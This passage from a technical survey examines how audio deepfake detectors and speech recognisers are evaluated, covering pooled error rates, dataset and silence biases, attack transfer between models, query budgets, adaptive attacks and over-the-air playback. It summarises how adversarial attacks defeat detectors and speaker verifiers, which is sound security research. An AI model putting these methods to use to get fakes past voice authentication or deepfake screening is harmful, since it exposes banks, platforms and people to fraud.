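| In-the-Wild | 19,963 | 11,816 | 37% | public figures, from online sources |

The name "ASVspoof 2021" alone doesn't identify a test set, because the challenge had more than one track. The same team came first on two of them, with an equal error rate of 1.3% on the logical access track and 15.6% on the deepfake track.

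The year in a dataset's name can also make its fakes seem newer than they are. The ASVspoof 2021 logical access track reuses the 2019 attack algorithms, and the attacks in the deepfake track represent the state of the art before 2020. ASVspoof 5 uses newer synthesisers, and seven of its 16 attacks include adversarial filters. Wang and colleagues also had contributors tune their ASVspoof 5 fakes against stand-in detectors to make them harder to detect.

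*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) introduced the In-the-Wild dataset and tested twelve detector designs on it. Their performance dropped sharply, in some cases to the level of random guessing. Researchers usually keep the whole dataset for testing, but *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) divides the dataset's 58 speakers into training, validation and test groups. The test is easier for a detector trained on part of In-the-Wild than for one trained only on other data, even if the training and test speakers differ.

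LibriSpeech and Speech Commands are speech recognition datasets that contain only genuine speech. LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings from 2015, has two test portions of just over five hours each, one with clean speech and one with noisier or more strongly accented speech.

Speech Commands contains one-second recordings of single words. *Listening to the World Improves Speech Command Recognition* (2017) lists about 64,700 recordings of 30 words in the 2017 version, and *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022) lists 105,829 recordings of 35 words in the 2018 version. Papers need to name the version, because *Speech Commands* (2018) reports better results with the 2018 version on equivalent test data. Attack success rates on Speech Commands and LibriSpeech are not comparable, because an attack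 on a Speech Commands recogniser only has to change which word it picks from a short list, whereas a targeted attack on LibriSpeech usually has to change a whole sentence.

### How a large subset dominates a pooled error rate

Researchers often pool fakes from many synthesisers and report a single equal error rate. If a share $w_m$ of the fakes comes from synthesiser $m$, the false acceptance rate for the whole pool is

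$$\text{FAR}_{\text{pool}}(\tau) = \sum_m w_m\,\text{FAR}_m(\tau)$$

The synthesiser with the most recordings has the greatest influence on this rate, and so on the threshold where it equals the false rejection rate. Suppose bona fide scores follow $N(3,1)$, fakes from an easy synthesiser follow $N(0,1)$ and fakes from a hard one follow $N(2,1)$. Separately, the two synthesisers give equal error rates of 6.7% and 30.9%. The pooled result depends on the mixture:

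| Share of fakes from the hard synthesiser | Pooled equal error rate | Hard fakes accepted at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3% | 65% |
| 50% | 21.5% | 42% |
| 95% | 30.1% | 32% |

The detector looks fairly good in the first row, but an attacker who always uses the hard synthesiser would get past it 65% of the time.

Kwok, Yip and colleagues show the same effect with real scores in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*. The equal-error threshold was −3.78 for one pairing of data subsets and 1.95 for another. When they merged the data, the threshold was −3.67, almost the same as for the first pairing.

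*The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled equal error rate of 12.48% for one baseline detector. The same detector's rate was 17.01% on sounds from one generator and 2.97% on sounds from the other. The training data included some sounds from the easier generator and none from the harder one, which may explain the gap.

The mixture of bona fide speech can matter even more. Liu and colleagues recalculated the equal error rate of the winning entry on the 2021 deepfake track for different sources, including the Voice Conversion Challenges (VCC) of 2018 and 2020.

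| Bona fide speech from | Fakes from | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| all sources | all sources | 15.63% |
| VCC 2018 | all sources | 23.39% |
| VCC 2020 | all sources | 16.98% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | all sources | 0.55% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.33% |

When the bona fide speech came from ASVspoof 2019, the source of its training data, the detector made almost no errors, even on fakes from elsewhere. Most of the 15.63% pooled error came from bona fide speech that it mistook for fake. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would probably have attributed the errors to the fakes.

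### Testing each synthesiser against each kind of genuine speech

Kwok and colleagues propose calculating these rates separately. They collected fakes from 164 synthesisers and bona fide speech from nine sources, including meetings, audiobooks, interviews and social media. Each combination of a synthesiser $m$ and a bona fide source $k$ forms its own test set with its own threshold, giving 1,476 equal error rates. They then report the average and the maximum over the synthesisers for each kind of genuine speech:

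$$\text{mEER}_k = \max_m \text{EER}_{k,m}$$

They keep the nine maxima separate instead of combining them into one score for deployment, because someone screening news broadcasts needs the result for news speech. These results are for two of their three detectors, both built on a pre-trained speech model called XLSR. The published table's title has a percent sign, but its values are fractions, so its 0.95 appears here as 95%.

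| Bona fide speech | Wav2Vec-SCL, average | Wav2Vec-SCL, maximum | Wav2Vec-Conformer, average | Wav2Vec-Conformer, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings, headset microphone | 7% | 73% | 11% | 95% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 14% | 90% | 11% | 94% |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 3% | 43% | 5% | 85% |
| LibriSpeech, other | 10% | 69% | 8% | 86% |
| VCTK | 1% | 31% | 1% | 40% |
| FakeAVCeleb, interviews | 12% | 75% | 20% | 98% |
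| In-the-Wild | 8% | 65% | 12% | 93% |
| EmoFake, emotional speech | 4% | 57% | 7% | 91% |
| AV-Deepfake-1M, interviews | 12% | 72% | 22% | 98% |

Both detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, which takes its genuine speech from VCTK, and both did best on VCTK. With the same detectors and fakes, a paper that used only VCTK would report an average error rate of 1%, while one that used interviews would report 12% to 22%.

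The choice of summary also affects how detectors compare. Over all nine sources, Wav2Vec-SCL averages 8% and Wav2Vec-Conformer 11%, a small difference, but their maxima average 64% and 87%. Rates this far above 50% mean that the hardest fakes usually outscored genuine speech.

Giving each synthesiser equal weight doesn't fully prevent one dataset from dominating the averages. The 2021 deepfake track supplied 110 of the 164 synthesisers, so the averages mostly describe fakes made before 2021. The maxima don't have this problem, but a single small or faulty subset could determine them.

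### Average or worst case

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) regrouped the Wav2Vec-SCL results by the kind of genuine speech and the year the fakes were released. The average equal error rate was low for fakes from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022, and much higher for 2024. The increase was largest for meetings, interviews and social media, and read speech remained the easiest.

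Berisha and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call coverage debt. Recordings differ in device, environment, codec, platform processing, speaking style, language, accent and synthesis tool. If training needs $n$ examples of every combination, the total is $n$ times the product of the number of options for each factor. With five options for each of these eight factors, there are $5^8$, or 390,625, combinations. One more codec adds another 78,125. Developers can't collect data as fast as the combinations multiply, and an attacker will look for one they missed. Berisha and colleagues conclude that security depends on the worst case, not the average.

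The calculation assumes that a detector learns nothing about one combination from the others, which is too pessimistic. Liu and colleagues list a later detector, built on a pre-trained speech model, that reached 2.85% on the 2021 deepfake track, compared with 15.6% for the challenge winner. The regrouped data can't show that better synthesis caused the whole increase in 2024, because that year's fakes include LlamaPartialSpoof, whose partly fake recordings pose a different problem.

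Berisha and colleagues are right to argue for the worst case if attackers can choose their tools and find out which ones work. A bank should care more about the one synthesiser that gets through than about the 163 that don't. The average is more useful to a platform estimating how many everyday fakes it will miss, if it is weighted to match what people upload. Berisha and colleagues' own figure plots averages with standard errors, so it doesn't show the worst case.

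Worst-case results are comparable only if the researchers tested the same synthesisers. Adding a synthesiser can raise the worst-case error but never lower it, so a paper that covers more synthesisers will tend to report a worse result for the same detector.

### Sixty-six languages and no genuine speech

Most of these datasets are in English. In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) generated 2,732 hours of fake speech in 66 languages with 24 synthesisers and tested 11 detectors on it. The corpus contains no bona fide speech, so they couldn't calculate an equal error rate. Instead, they set each detector's threshold at the equal-error point on a pool of six existing test sets and measured the share of new fakes it rejected.

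The share of fakes that a detector rejected varied widely between languages. Nes2Net rejected 99.8% of the Chechen fakes and 0.01% of the Catalan ones. AASIST3 rejected nearly all the fakes that the synthesiser Piper made in Danish and almost none that it made in Welsh, a difference of 99.5 percentage points. Borodin and colleagues used Piper's default voice for each language, so some of that difference could come from the voice. They also selected these contrasts as the most illustrative, so the contrasts aren't typical.

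Forty-five of the 66 languages have little recorded speech available, under a definition based on the Common Voice collection. Borodin and colleagues write that several detectors become noticeably worse on these languages, but in their averages, 10 of the 11 detectors rejected a larger share of fakes in these languages than in all 66 together.

Testing only on fakes can show that a detector fails at a given threshold, as Nes2Net did in Catalan, but not that it works, because a detector that rejected everything would score 100%. AASIST3 had the highest average rejection rate, 90.4%, but its equal error rate on the calibration data was 41.1%, so at the threshold used it also rejected about 41% of the genuine speech in that data. The new fakes may have been easy to detect, or AASIST3 may give low scores to any unfamiliar recording, including genuine ones.

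Borodin and colleagues deliberately left out genuine speech because, if it came from other datasets, a detector might separate the recordings by source instead of by whether they were fake. The same problem can arise in cross-testing, which often pairs genuine speech and fakes from different collections. Liu and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by scoring each recording only by the proportion of it that contained no speech. With genuine speech from ASVspoof 2019, this score had an equal error rate of 25.0% against fakes from the same source and 9.2% against fakes from the VCC data. Fair comparisons between languages would need genuine recordings with matching speakers, texts and equipment.

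### Silence at the ends of recordings

In ASVspoof 2019, genuine recordings begin with a median of 0.77 seconds of silence, and fakes with 0.05 seconds. Elabid and Arar trained a simple classifier on the lengths of the silences alone, and it reached an equal error rate of 18.8%. It did no better than guessing on In-the-Wild.

They then measured how much a real detector depends on this cue. They left a pre-trained speech model, WavLM Base, unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers, with and without trimming the silence at the ends. For one version based on the fourth layer, the equal error rates were:

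| Training audio | ASVspoof 2019, untrimmed | ASVspoof 2019, trimmed | In-the-Wild, untrimmed | In-the-Wild, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 1.48% | 7.75% | 18.26% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% | 16.93% | 15.08% |

Trimming silence from the test recordings but not the training recordings made the error rate on ASVspoof 2019 five times as high. Training on trimmed audio gave a worse score on the untrimmed benchmark but a slightly better one on In-the-Wild. Choosing a detector by its score on untrimmed ASVspoof 2019 could therefore favor one that relies more on silence.

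Trimming also changed which layers looked best. On ASVspoof 2019, the layer rankings with and without trimming had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.58, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. With 12 layers, that means about 14 of the 66 pairs were in a different order.

A description of silence trimming is incomplete without the threshold, which affects the error rate. These results come from removing sound at the ends that was more than 40 dB below the loudest part. Trimming the test audio at that threshold raised the fourth layer's error rate by about 6.3 percentage points, compared with at least 10.6 points at the stricter thresholds of 20 and 15 dB. Some of the difference may be because the stricter thresholds also remove quiet speech. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 removed the silence at the ends of the evaluation recordings, so its results shouldn't depend on this cue.

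### Clip length, codecs and labels

Many detectors take exactly four seconds of audio. Zhu and colleagues keep the first four seconds of longer recordings and pad shorter ones with zeros, while Elabid and Arar take the middle four seconds without padding. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* found that most detectors did better with longer input, so scores from papers that use different lengths aren't fully comparable.

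Padding seems to matter less than silence. In Elabid and Arar's comparison, adding zeros raised or lowered the equal error rate by at most 0.25 percentage points on ASVspoof 2019 and by 0.7 to 1.1 points on In-the-Wild.

Sampling rates and codecs determine how much of the sound reaches the detector. Audio sampled at 8 kHz can't contain frequencies above 4 kHz, where some traces of synthesis may lie. A 16 kHz file can also lack these frequencies if it was converted from a lower rate. For ASVspoof 5, the organisers reduced some recordings to 8 kHz, compressed them and converted them back to 16 kHz.

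Liu and colleagues measured how transmission affected the ten best entries in the 2021 logical access track. For one voice conversion attack, the median minimum t-DCF was about 0.4 without any codec and more than 0.8 after the recordings passed through a public telephone network. A paper that tested only the original files would make this attack look much easier to detect.

Datasets can also differ in how they label the same kind of recording. Some contain real speech that a vocoder, the component that turns a synthesiser's output into sound, has rebuilt without changing the words. Zhu and colleagues label this speech as real, and their detector was right on only 2% of WaveFake. If they had labelled it as fake, nearly all of the detector's decisions on WaveFake would have been correct.

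### Subsets and overlap with the training data

Researchers often test only part of a dataset, as Zhou and Wang did when they measured threshold transfer. Others test more than the official set. Dar and Ross scored 181,566 recordings from the 2021 logical access track, although the official evaluation subset has 148,176. Judging by the total, they appear to have included the smaller subset used for practice submissions and a hidden subset from which the organisers had removed the pauses. If so, their 17.39% for AASIST isn't directly comparable with results on the official subset.

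*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), which presents a commercial detector, quotes leaderboard results of 0.38% to 0.79% for four rivals on ASVspoof 5, but notes that the leaderboard doesn't document which recordings it used. A fifth company's detector scored 5.5% on the official evaluation set. Some of that gap may come from the recordings, but readers can't tell how much.

Overlap between training and test data can make a detector look better than it is. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026), a study of audio search, found that one popular training collection contained nearly a fifth of the recordings in a standard test set. To prevent a similar overlap, the organisers of ASVspoof 5 removed every evaluation speaker who also appears in LibriSpeech. Both datasets come from the same audiobook source, and developers often use LibriSpeech for pre-training.

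*Pulse or Provenance?* (2026) measured how overlap between training and test data affects scores in video deepfake detection. Many of the test fakes combined the same two people as fakes in the training data. After the researchers removed those training fakes, one detector's area under the curve was 0.759, compared with 0.819 after removing the same kind of data at random, so the overlap had inflated the score by about 0.06. Overlap can also lower scores. Removing real training videos that were the source of test fakes improved the results by 0.01 to 0.04, perhaps because a detector that has learned to treat a video as real is more likely to miss a fake made from it.

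Comparing file names is not enough to rule out overlap between test and training audio. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) compared 40,000 recordings with the training examples that its detector retrieved as most similar. It found no shared speakers, utterances or files, but every recording had a match from the same broad source collection. The detector could still have benefited from familiar microphones, rooms or processing.

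## Target models and attack conditions

An attack that works on one model may fail on another, even with the same recordings and the same definition of success. Olivier and Raj showed this by running several attacks on seven speech recognisers, using the clean test portion of LibriSpeech. The recognisers date from 2022 or earlier, but the study is still useful because it kept the recordings and attack settings the same across models.

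### Seven recognisers under the same attacks

Two of the recognisers used LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes sound step by step, and two used transformers. In each pair, one model had only an encoder and the other also had a decoder that writes out the text. The other three recognisers were versions of wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled speech before developers fine-tune it on transcribed speech.

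The table compares two attacks on 100 recordings. The Carlini–Wagner attack is targeted and white-box, and looks for a small perturbation that produces the attacker's sentence. The genetic attack is untargeted and black-box, and improves altered recordings by trial and error, here at an average of 20 dB.

| Recogniser | Word error rate, clean | Carlini–Wagner: success rate | Carlini–Wagner: signal-to-noise ratio | Genetic: word error rate |
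|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, encoder and decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
| LSTM, encoder only | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer, encoder and decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer, encoder only | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours of transcripts | 6.3% | 100% | 35 dB | 13.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 100% | 35 dB | 16.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% |

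Of the seven models, the LSTM with a decoder resisted the Carlini–Wagner attack best and the genetic attack worst. The Carlini–Wagner attack failed on a third of the inputs to this model, even with noise about 400 times as powerful, relative to the speech, as the noise that always worked on the transformer encoder. A researcher who ran only one of the two attacks would call the LSTMs either the most or the least secure of the seven, depending on the attack.

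A third attack, projected gradient descent, was also less effective on transformers than on LSTMs. Olivier and Raj find this disagreement with the Carlini–Wagner results hard to explain. They recommend testing new attacks on several models and new models with several attacks.

Olivier and Raj also had trouble comparing their weak results for the Kenansville attack with those of its inventors, who, they write, "report different metrics to measure distortion, and evaluate on a different dataset". The inventors' published examples sounded worse than LibriSpeech even before the attack, so it may work best on recordings that are already hard to transcribe. The genetic attack's inventors had tested it only on Speech Commands, with ten possible words. To get some successes on whole sentences, Olivier and Raj had to drop the target phrase and count any transcription error as a success.

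### When attacks transfer

Attackers often can't examine the system they want to fool, so they build the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. Abdullah and colleagues found in 2021 that attacks on speech systems almost never transferred if they relied on gradients, which measure how changes to the input affect the model's output. Transfer failed even between two models that the researchers had trained separately with the same architecture, data, settings and random seeds.

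A year later, Olivier and Raj got a more mixed result. They limited the untargeted attack to 25 dB. In the table, a high word error rate against the true text means the untargeted attack transferred, and a low word error rate against the attacker's text means the targeted attack transferred.

| Attack built on | Tested on | Untargeted: word error rate against the true text | Targeted: word error rate against the attacker's text |
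|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, encoder only | LSTM, encoder and decoder | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM, encoder only | Transformer, encoder and decoder | 34% | 108% |
| LSTM, encoder only | LSTM with the same encoder | 121% | 86% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |
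| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 46% | 91% |

The first two rows agree with the 2021 finding. Transfer was strongest between models that shared an encoder, such as the two wav2vec 2.0 base models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. A shared encoder doesn't fully explain transfer, because the targeted attack also transferred partly from the large wav2vec 2.0 model to the base model, despite their different architectures and starting weights. Transfer in these targeted results was limited, though. At a word error rate of 48% against the attacker's text, the recogniser still gets about half of the words wrong, and many such transcripts would fail an exact-match rule.

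Researchers from both teams then worked together on *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022). They demonstrated transferable targeted attacks on wav2vec 2.0 and three similar models, and concluded that the main cause was self-supervised pretraining, in which a model learns from unlabelled speech. The 2021 result was therefore probably right for the recognisers of its time, but the newer models behaved differently. The 2021 result also applied only to gradient-based attacks. Abdullah and colleagues noted that signal-processing attacks, which exploit the way a system extracts features from sound, depend less on the particular model.

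In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested current recognisers in a common commercial situation, where a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private. They built untargeted attacks on the public model, kept the signal-to-noise ratio at 27 dB or more, and never queried the private one. The attacks raised the word error rate of a Whisper Medium model fine-tuned on Polish from 9.6% to 86.7%, and the average across four models and three languages from 16.4% to 92.6%.

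Two of the four models were versions of Whisper, which was trained on transcribed speech. So self-supervised pretraining isn't necessary for an untargeted attack to transfer, at least when the target is a fine-tuned copy of the model the attacker used.

Transfer between unrelated models is less predictable. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that attacks built on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT didn't transfer to Whisper-small. Suggested reasons include that Whisper can fill in damaged words from context and that it represents sound differently. But *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports transfer in the opposite direction, from Whisper-small to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. That attack changes features of the speech and rebuilds the waveform with a vocoder, so the two papers differ in the type of attack as well as the direction of transfer.

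Direction alone can make a large difference in speaker verification. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, tried to make four verifiers accept the wrong speaker, using the same attack settings each time:

| Attack built on | Success on RawNet | Success on ECAPA | Success on ResNet | Success on XVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | 100% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 23.0% |
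| ECAPA | 72.0% | 100% | 49.1% | 78.2% |
| ResNet | 36.9% | 41.8% | 100% | 62.4% |
| XVector | 51.1% | 56.7% | 45.1% | 100% |

The attack succeeded 72% of the time when it was built on ECAPA and tested against RawNet, but 14.3% of the time in the reverse direction. A paper that built its attack on RawNet would report an average transfer rate of 16% to the other three verifiers, and one that used ECAPA would report 66%. An attack built on three verifiers at once did better, succeeding against the fourth 88.9% of the time when the fourth was RawNet and 70.3% when it was ECAPA.

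These rates might be higher with a different stopping rule. The attack stopped as soon as the verifier used to build it accepted the recording, which probably left little margin for differences between verifiers.

### Eight attacks on twelve deepfake detectors

In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025) make a similar comparison for deepfake detectors. They trained six detectors that read the raw waveform and six that read spectrograms, all on the same mixture of ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 2021 and CodecFake. They then tested all twelve on those datasets, ASVspoof 5 and WaveFake. Four of their eight attacks make general changes to the sound through pitch shifting, median filtering, added noise and coarser rounding. The other four use the detector's gradients.

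The table shows the area under the curve for the six raw-waveform detectors, averaged over the five datasets:

| Detector | No attack | Median filtering | Added noise | Carlini–Wagner | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| R2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| R3 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| R4 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
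| R5 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| R6 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Projected gradient descent did the most damage to every detector in the table, but the ranking of the other attacks varied by detector. On R3 and R4, median filtering was much more effective than Carlini–Wagner, although it requires no knowledge of the detector. On R1, R5 and R6, the area under the curve was higher with median filtering than with no attack. A paper that tested only one detector could therefore present median filtering as a serious threat or as a defence, depending on which detector it used.

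Uddin and colleagues leave some of the conditions behind these numbers unclear. They list several strengths for each attack, such as amplitude limits from 0.001 to 0.2 for a one-step gradient attack, but their results tables don't show which strength produced which score. They measured distortion on one detector, mostly at the mildest strengths. They also don't say whether they altered the bona fide recordings as well as the fakes. A real attacker has no reason to alter bona fide recordings, and altering both classes would lower the area under the curve further if each class's scores moved towards the other's.

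The spectrogram results contain errors. An equal error rate of $e$ limits the area under the curve. The detector accepts a share $1-e$ of genuine recordings when it accepts a share $e$ of fakes. It accepts at least that many at any higher false acceptance rate, and at most that many at any lower one, so

$$(1-e)^2 \;\le\; \text{AUC} \;\le\; 1-e^2$$

For one spectrogram detector under pitch shifting on ASVspoof 2021, the paper reports an equal error rate of 23% and an area under the ROC curve of 0.54, but that equal error rate implies an area of at least 0.59. On ASVspoof 5, each of the six spectrogram detectors has identical scores under all four gradient attacks, probably because of a copying mistake. The raw-waveform results are more consistent, although one detector's area without an attack is also too low for its equal error rate.

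### Access, queries and optimisation steps

"Black-box" can describe very different amounts of access. In their study of defences for speaker recognition, Chen and colleagues use it for an attacker who sends inputs to the target and sees the outputs. Nafez and colleagues use it for an attacker who never queries the target. A given success rate is more worrying in the second case, because the target's owner would see no unusual traffic before the attack.

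When attackers do send queries, the number matters. Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025), in *Decoding Deception*, describe a black-box attack that estimates a gradient from a model's outputs. For sample $i$ of the waveform $x$, it compares the results of moving that sample up and down by a small amount $h$:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ scores the model's output and $e_i$ picks out the sample. Each estimate takes two queries. A four-second recording at 16 kHz has 64,000 samples, so estimating the whole gradient once would take 128,000 queries. The attack therefore works on randomly chosen samples. Two papers could report the same success rate for attacks that use very different numbers of queries. One attack might go almost undetected on a paid service, while the other would be expensive and easy to block. The queries used to build an attack are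 separate from the repeated attempts that best-of-many counting covers.

White-box attacks also have a budget, the number of optimisation steps. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022) used ten steps of projected gradient descent, Wang and colleagues used at most 20, and Olivier and Raj used 100. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) used 1,000 steps of another optimiser and restarted the attack five times.

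Step size also matters. Wang and colleagues allowed each sample to change by up to 0.01, in steps of 0.0005. Twenty such steps add up to 0.01, so a sample could reach the limit in 20 steps only if every step moved it in the same direction. Uddin and colleagues give a "step size" of 20 for projected gradient descent, with limits of at most 0.06. They probably mean 20 steps, in which case they don't report the step size.

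A weak attack can make a model look secure. Aravindhan G and colleagues used a one-step attack on a distilled version of Whisper large-v3, which raised its word error rate only from 2.1% to 3.8% at about 25 dB. Nafez and colleagues used an attack with many steps on Whisper Large V3 Turbo and got a word error rate of 128% at 27 dB or more. The studies also used different models and languages (English in the first, Polish in the second), but attack strength probably explains much of the gap.

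Results on commercial services are also uncertain because the vendor can replace the model without changing the product's name. Such a change could greatly affect an attack's success. The same attack on Polish speech gave a word error rate of 86.7% for ordinarily fine-tuned Whisper Medium and 24.2% for a version that Nafez and colleagues had fine-tuned to resist it. If a vendor made a similar update, earlier results would no longer describe the service. Readers therefore need the test date and, where the vendor provides one, the model version. Commercial results may also differ from laboratory ones for reasons nobody outside the company can check. FakeBob's near-total failure on a commercial verifier, despite its high success rates elsewhere, may be an example.

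### Attackers who know about the defence

Attacks can be adaptive, meaning they take the target's defence into account, or non-adaptive. They also differ in their access to the model (white-box or black-box), so Chen and colleagues distinguish four cases. They tested 22 ways of transforming the input to remove perturbations, and most became ineffective once the attacker adapted to them. Earlier studies of defences for speaker recognition had used only a few non-adaptive attacks on different models, tasks and datasets, so Chen and colleagues concluded that nobody could compare those defences fairly.

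MP3 compression can remove some of the perturbation from a recording, but which type of compression worked better as a defence depended on the attacker's access to the model. Variable bit rate compression was harder to get past than constant bit rate compression for adaptive black-box attacks, but easier for adaptive white-box attacks.

Nafez and colleagues show how knowledge of a defence can reverse a ranking of recognisers. They compared training methods that expose the recogniser to attacked recordings. For the adaptive test, the attacker used the same training method on different data to make a substitute, and built the attack on that. These are the word error rates for Whisper Medium in Polish:

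| Attacked recordings used in training | No attack | Attack built on the public model | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Built on the public model | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% |
| Built on the public model and on the recogniser itself | 13.1% | 30.2% | 46.8% |
| TransferBreaker, the proposed mixture | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

Training only on attacks against the public model gave the best protection from such attacks and the worst from an adaptive attacker. This adaptive attacker had no access to the recogniser's parameters or training data and sent it no queries. An attacker with more access might do better, so the 44.1% result applies to one kind of adaptive attack, and "robust to adaptive attacks" would be too broad a description.

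Retraining on one attack may not help against others. In *DeePen* (2025), a deepfake detector retrained on Gaussian noise improved by 26.6 points against that noise but got 14.3 points worse against autotune. Its average gain over all the conditions tested was 2.3 points. A paper that tested only on the noise used for retraining would make the defence look more than ten times as effective as it was on average.

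Uddin and colleagues also retrained four of their detectors on attacked recordings, after which the two raw-waveform detectors reached an average area under the curve of 0.76. They don't say whether they recomputed the gradient attacks for the retrained detectors. If they reused the old recordings, the attacks were designed for the detectors as they were before retraining, and part of the improvement may disappear under new attacks.

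### Playback in a room

A simple model of what the target receives when a loudspeaker plays the attacked recording $x + \delta$ is

$$y = h * (x + \delta) + n$$

where $n$ is the background noise. The impulse response $h$ describes how the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone alter the sound, and the asterisk stands for convolution, which adds up the delayed and weakened echoes. Moving the microphone changes $h$, so it can change the result.

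Researchers use "over the air" for very different versions of this setup. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) used an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs echoes. Wang and colleagues used a soundproof studio, with three loudspeakers costing from $50 to $300 and three phones as microphones, at a distance of 0.3 metres. *Imperio* (2019) used an office, a meeting room and a lecture room of 77 square metres, with and without a clear line between loudspeaker and microphone. More echo didn't always hurt the attack, which worked best in the lecture room, where the reverberation time (how long sounds take to fade) was longest.

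Many papers don't report whether an attack works outside a digital test. For their overview, Abdullah and colleagues emailed researchers to ask about missing details, including whether attacks would work over the air or through a telephone network. Their table has separate symbols for untested attacks that the researchers expected to work and for those they expected to fail, so some of the apparent failures are predictions. When nobody replied, Abdullah and colleagues entered their own judgement.

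Simulated rooms let researchers test many conditions, but an attack that succeeds in simulation may fail in a real room. The attacks in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) did far worse in a real office than in simulation, and at first none produced the exact target phrase. The researchers then rebuilt the attack for reverberation times of 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, which probably included the office's. The rebuilt attack had a success rate of 8.4%, and two of the 50 recordings worked every time. If each recording was played the same number of times, those two produced almost half of the successes.

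Even in simulation, the room can change an attack's success rate. *VenoMave* (2020) tests an attack that corrupts a recogniser's training data. The attack succeeded 86.7% of the time on the original audio files and between 33.3% and 73.3% of the time in three simulated rooms with different amounts of reverberation.

Background noise can matter more than the room. In *AS2T*, Chen and colleagues simulated playback of an untargeted attack on speaker identification. It succeeded 85.3% of the time with simulated impulse responses and 80.0% with real ones, a fairly small difference. The type of noise made a much larger one:

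| Signal-to-noise ratio in the room | White noise | Music | Many people talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 69.7% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| 10 dB | 7.5% | 85.4% | 90.9% |
| 0 dB | 1.3% | 59.6% | 73.4% |

White noise at 20 dB reduced the success rate slightly more than talking at 0 dB, although the talking was 100 times as powerful relative to the attack. An attack tested "in noise at 10 dB" could therefore have a success rate of 7.5% or 90.9%, depending on the type of noise. The noise may also cause some identification errors by itself, which would be counted as successes for an untargeted attack.

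The attack that works best at 0.3 metres from the microphone may not work best at three metres. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), a study of agents that take audio input, found that inaudible attacks lost more of their effect as the distance grew, because they depend more on the strength of the arriving sound and on the microphone's hardware.

*Room for Error* (Cullen, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) studied these effects on a much larger scale, with more than 8 million simulated evaluations alongside real-world tests. Taking the acoustics into account raised the word error rate of Whisper and wav2vec by up to 94.5% in relative terms, so a rate of 40% would become about 78%. A typical increase could be much smaller, but one of that size is large enough to reverse many comparisons between attacks.

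Cullen and colleagues also propose measuring the signal-to-noise ratio in two forms, one for how noticeable the attack is at its source and one for its effect on the victim's device. Suppose someone talks half a metre from a voice assistant while a hidden loudspeaker four metres from the assistant plays only the perturbation, and each sound is equally loud one metre from its source. Without echoes, sound weakens by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so the speech is 18 dB stronger than the perturbation at the assistant. For a listener half a metre from the loudspeaker and four metres from the person talking, the perturbation is 18 dB stronger than the speech. A paper could report either figure as the attack's signal-to-noise ratio, and the two differ by 36 dB.

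Genuine speech should also match the attacks in room conditions, as *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) shows for replayed speech. The challenge organisers combined three room sizes, three levels of reverberation and three distances between talker and microphone to create 27 environments. They simulated nine kinds of replay attack in each, for 243 conditions in total, and passed the genuine speech through the same 27 environments. Researchers can therefore compare error rates while changing only the distance or only the loudspeaker, which they cannot do when each paper tests in its own room.

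## Sample size and uncertainty

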